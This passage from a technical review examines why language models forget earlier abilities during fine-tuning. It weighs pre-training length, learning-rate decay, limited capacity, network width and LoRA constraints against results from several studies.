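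The decline did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Its size may have protected it, but it had also been trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B had only about 430 per parameter and would have needed some 17 trillion tokens to match. The comparison therefore cannot show that a larger model tolerates the same weight change better.

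*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support, reporting that longer pre-training can make language models, including those with billions of parameters, less stable during fine-tuning. It measures whether small disturbances lead to separate solutions, which is related to forgetting but not the same.

### Too much text, or too low a learning rate?

Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, as developers usually do, contributes more to the fragility than the amount of text does.

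The argument rests on how the learning rate limits the curvature where gradient descent can settle. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½hx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. A step at learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the weight cannot settle there. This limit on h is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. A lower rate therefore allows a model to settle where the loss curves more sharply, and there the same weight change raises the loss more. Language models are trained with more complicated methods, so this limit is only a guide.

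Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pre-training before a final decay. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply during the decay. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

Learning-rate decay may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run of their own small models, and sensitivity still increased with the amount of text. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of decay from the effect of more text.

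Watts and colleagues changed the pre-training recipe directly. They found that higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods both reduced later forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse. A decay over 20% of training gave the best base model, but 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which chooses weights to minimise

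the largest value of L(θ + ε) over all changes ε no longer than ρ

L is the pre-training loss and ρ is a small fixed distance. The method favours weights where small changes raise the pre-training loss only a little. In a 60-million-parameter model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, the method cut the rise in pre-training loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1, at the same fine-tuning loss.

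They then applied the method to OLMo-2-1B during only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. The drop in general scores was 31% smaller after training on one mathematics dataset, 22% smaller after another and 35% smaller after instruction tuning, but no smaller after training on music.

How abruptly fine-tuning begins also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisited the OLMo-1B experiments and replaced the sudden change of training objective with a gradual one. With this change, longer pre-training did less damage at the learning rate that was best for the new task. So a base model's fragility depends on choices made before and during fine-tuning, as well as on its size.

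### Is capacity measured or inferred?

The third possibility is that small models have little spare capacity. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, argue that models below one billion parameters operate near "capacity saturation", with few parameters left for new material. They fine-tuned five models on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of the same kind.

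| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 |

Full fine-tuning hurt the two smallest models and helped the other three. Nair and Tao did not measure capacity, but their results point to a cause other than limited capacity. After training, LoRA's additions can be merged into the original weights to give an ordinary model of the same size, so full fine-tuning could in principle have reached the same weights. Yet the loss of the 135-million-parameter model settled at about 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.74 with LoRA. The model evidently had enough capacity for the lower loss, but full fine-tuning did not reach it.

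The size comparison is also weak because the models come from four families and each method used one learning rate throughout. All the tests were in mathematics, so they provide little evidence about other domains. In the most dramatic failure, the Qwen model fell to 0% on one test after full fine-tuning, but it had scored only 2.33% before.

Marek and colleagues make a better case for a capacity limit. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, the six-million-parameter model they pre-trained on 100 billion tokens could hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They also trained small models on English and Spanish together and found that the models could not reach a low loss in both. Limited capacity can explain this result, but forgetting cannot, because the models learned both languages at the same time.

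They then taught Spanish to two models that had mainly learned English, with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. One had received 20 tokens of pre-training per parameter and the other 17,000. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, while the heavily trained one could improve only by getting worse in English. In related tests, a strong penalty prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss in Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

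Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred capacity from model size and pre-training loss rather than measuring the information stored. The lightly trained model had also learned less English to begin with, so it had less to forget. A sharply curved loss would make a heavily trained model harder to fine-tune even if it still had spare capacity.

Results from Watts and colleagues help to separate these explanations. Their ordinary and sharpness-aware models had the same number of parameters and were pre-trained on the same 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter), but the sharpness-aware model forgot much less. Sharpness-aware models also forgot less when compared with ordinary models that had equal pre-training loss. A lack of spare capacity therefore cannot have caused most of the ordinary model's forgetting. It may still matter when models are pre-trained on more tokens per parameter,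 and Marek and colleagues note that some have received as many as 60,000.

### Why wider networks sometimes forget less

Widening a network adds capacity, so comparing networks of different widths is another way to check whether spare capacity reduces forgetting. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) reported that width reduced forgetting by a surprisingly large amount, and suggested lazy training as one of several possible reasons.

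The benefit requires many extra units. In Guha and Lakshman's experiment on rotated digits, each doubling of the width reduced forgetting by about one point, except the last, which didn't reduce it at all. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so each added unit reduced forgetting by less. On photographs of house numbers, forgetting rose with width in networks with two or three hidden layers.

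Capacity is probably not the main reason for the benefit. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) widened image networks under two sets of scaling rules. Under the first, wider networks train more lazily, meaning that their features change less, while under the second, known as μP, features change by about the same amount at every width. Forgetting fell with width only under the first set of rules, although both added the same number of parameters.

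This helps explain earlier disagreements. According to Graldi and colleagues, one reply to Mirzadeh and colleagues found that longer training removed the advantage of width. Graldi and colleagues repeated that experiment and found that longer training also moved the networks further from the lazy regime. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds a benefit from width when training is nearly linear and stops early.

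A lazy network, which hardly changes its features, may learn the new task poorly. Graldi and colleagues found the best overall accuracy at an intermediate amount of feature change, which was about the same at every width. They used image networks without large-scale pre-training, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, it suggests that comparisons between model sizes should check whether the larger model's features changed as much as the smaller one's.

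### LoRA as a constraint

LoRA restricts weight updates by design, so its effects should not be confused with any protection that comes from model size. The standard early comparison with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which found that LoRA learned less from the new data and forgot less of what the model could already do.

Later work has found exceptions to both halves of that title. Nair and Tao found that LoRA learned more than full fine-tuning in their two smallest models and less in their two largest. Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more, but they used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Nair and Tao gave LoRA ten times the rate of full fine-tuning because the update it adds to the weights starts at zero.

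Nair and Tao also argue that LoRA keeps a model close to its original weights because the size of the change cannot exceed a multiple of ‖B‖ × ‖A‖, the product of the sizes of its two trained matrices. This bound is correct, but it sets no fixed limit because training can make A and B larger. LoRA restricts the number of directions in which each layer's weights can change, but not how far they can move.

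A fixed rank is also a tighter restriction on a larger model. For a square layer of width w, LoRA with rank r trains 2r/w times as many parameters as full fine-tuning. At a rank of 8, that is 1.6% for a width of 1,000 and 0.4% for a width of 4,000. If a larger model forgets less under LoRA, the tighter restriction may be responsible. But the restriction does not guarantee protection, since Riemer and colleagues used LoRA and found that larger models lost more.

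The five-pass experiments by Chavan and colleagues show most clearly how a constraint and model size can work together. Ordinary fine-tuning severely harmed all four Qwen3 models, while subspace tuning almost eliminated forgetting in the two largest. Subspace tuning leaves 1% of directions free, which is 20 in a layer 2,000 wide and 50 in one 5,000 wide, so the larger models had more free directions.

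This is indirect evidence that larger models have spare capacity. They could learn the science questions almost entirely within directions that their existing abilities hardly used. Ordinary fine-tuning did not keep to those directions, so even the largest model forgot heavily.
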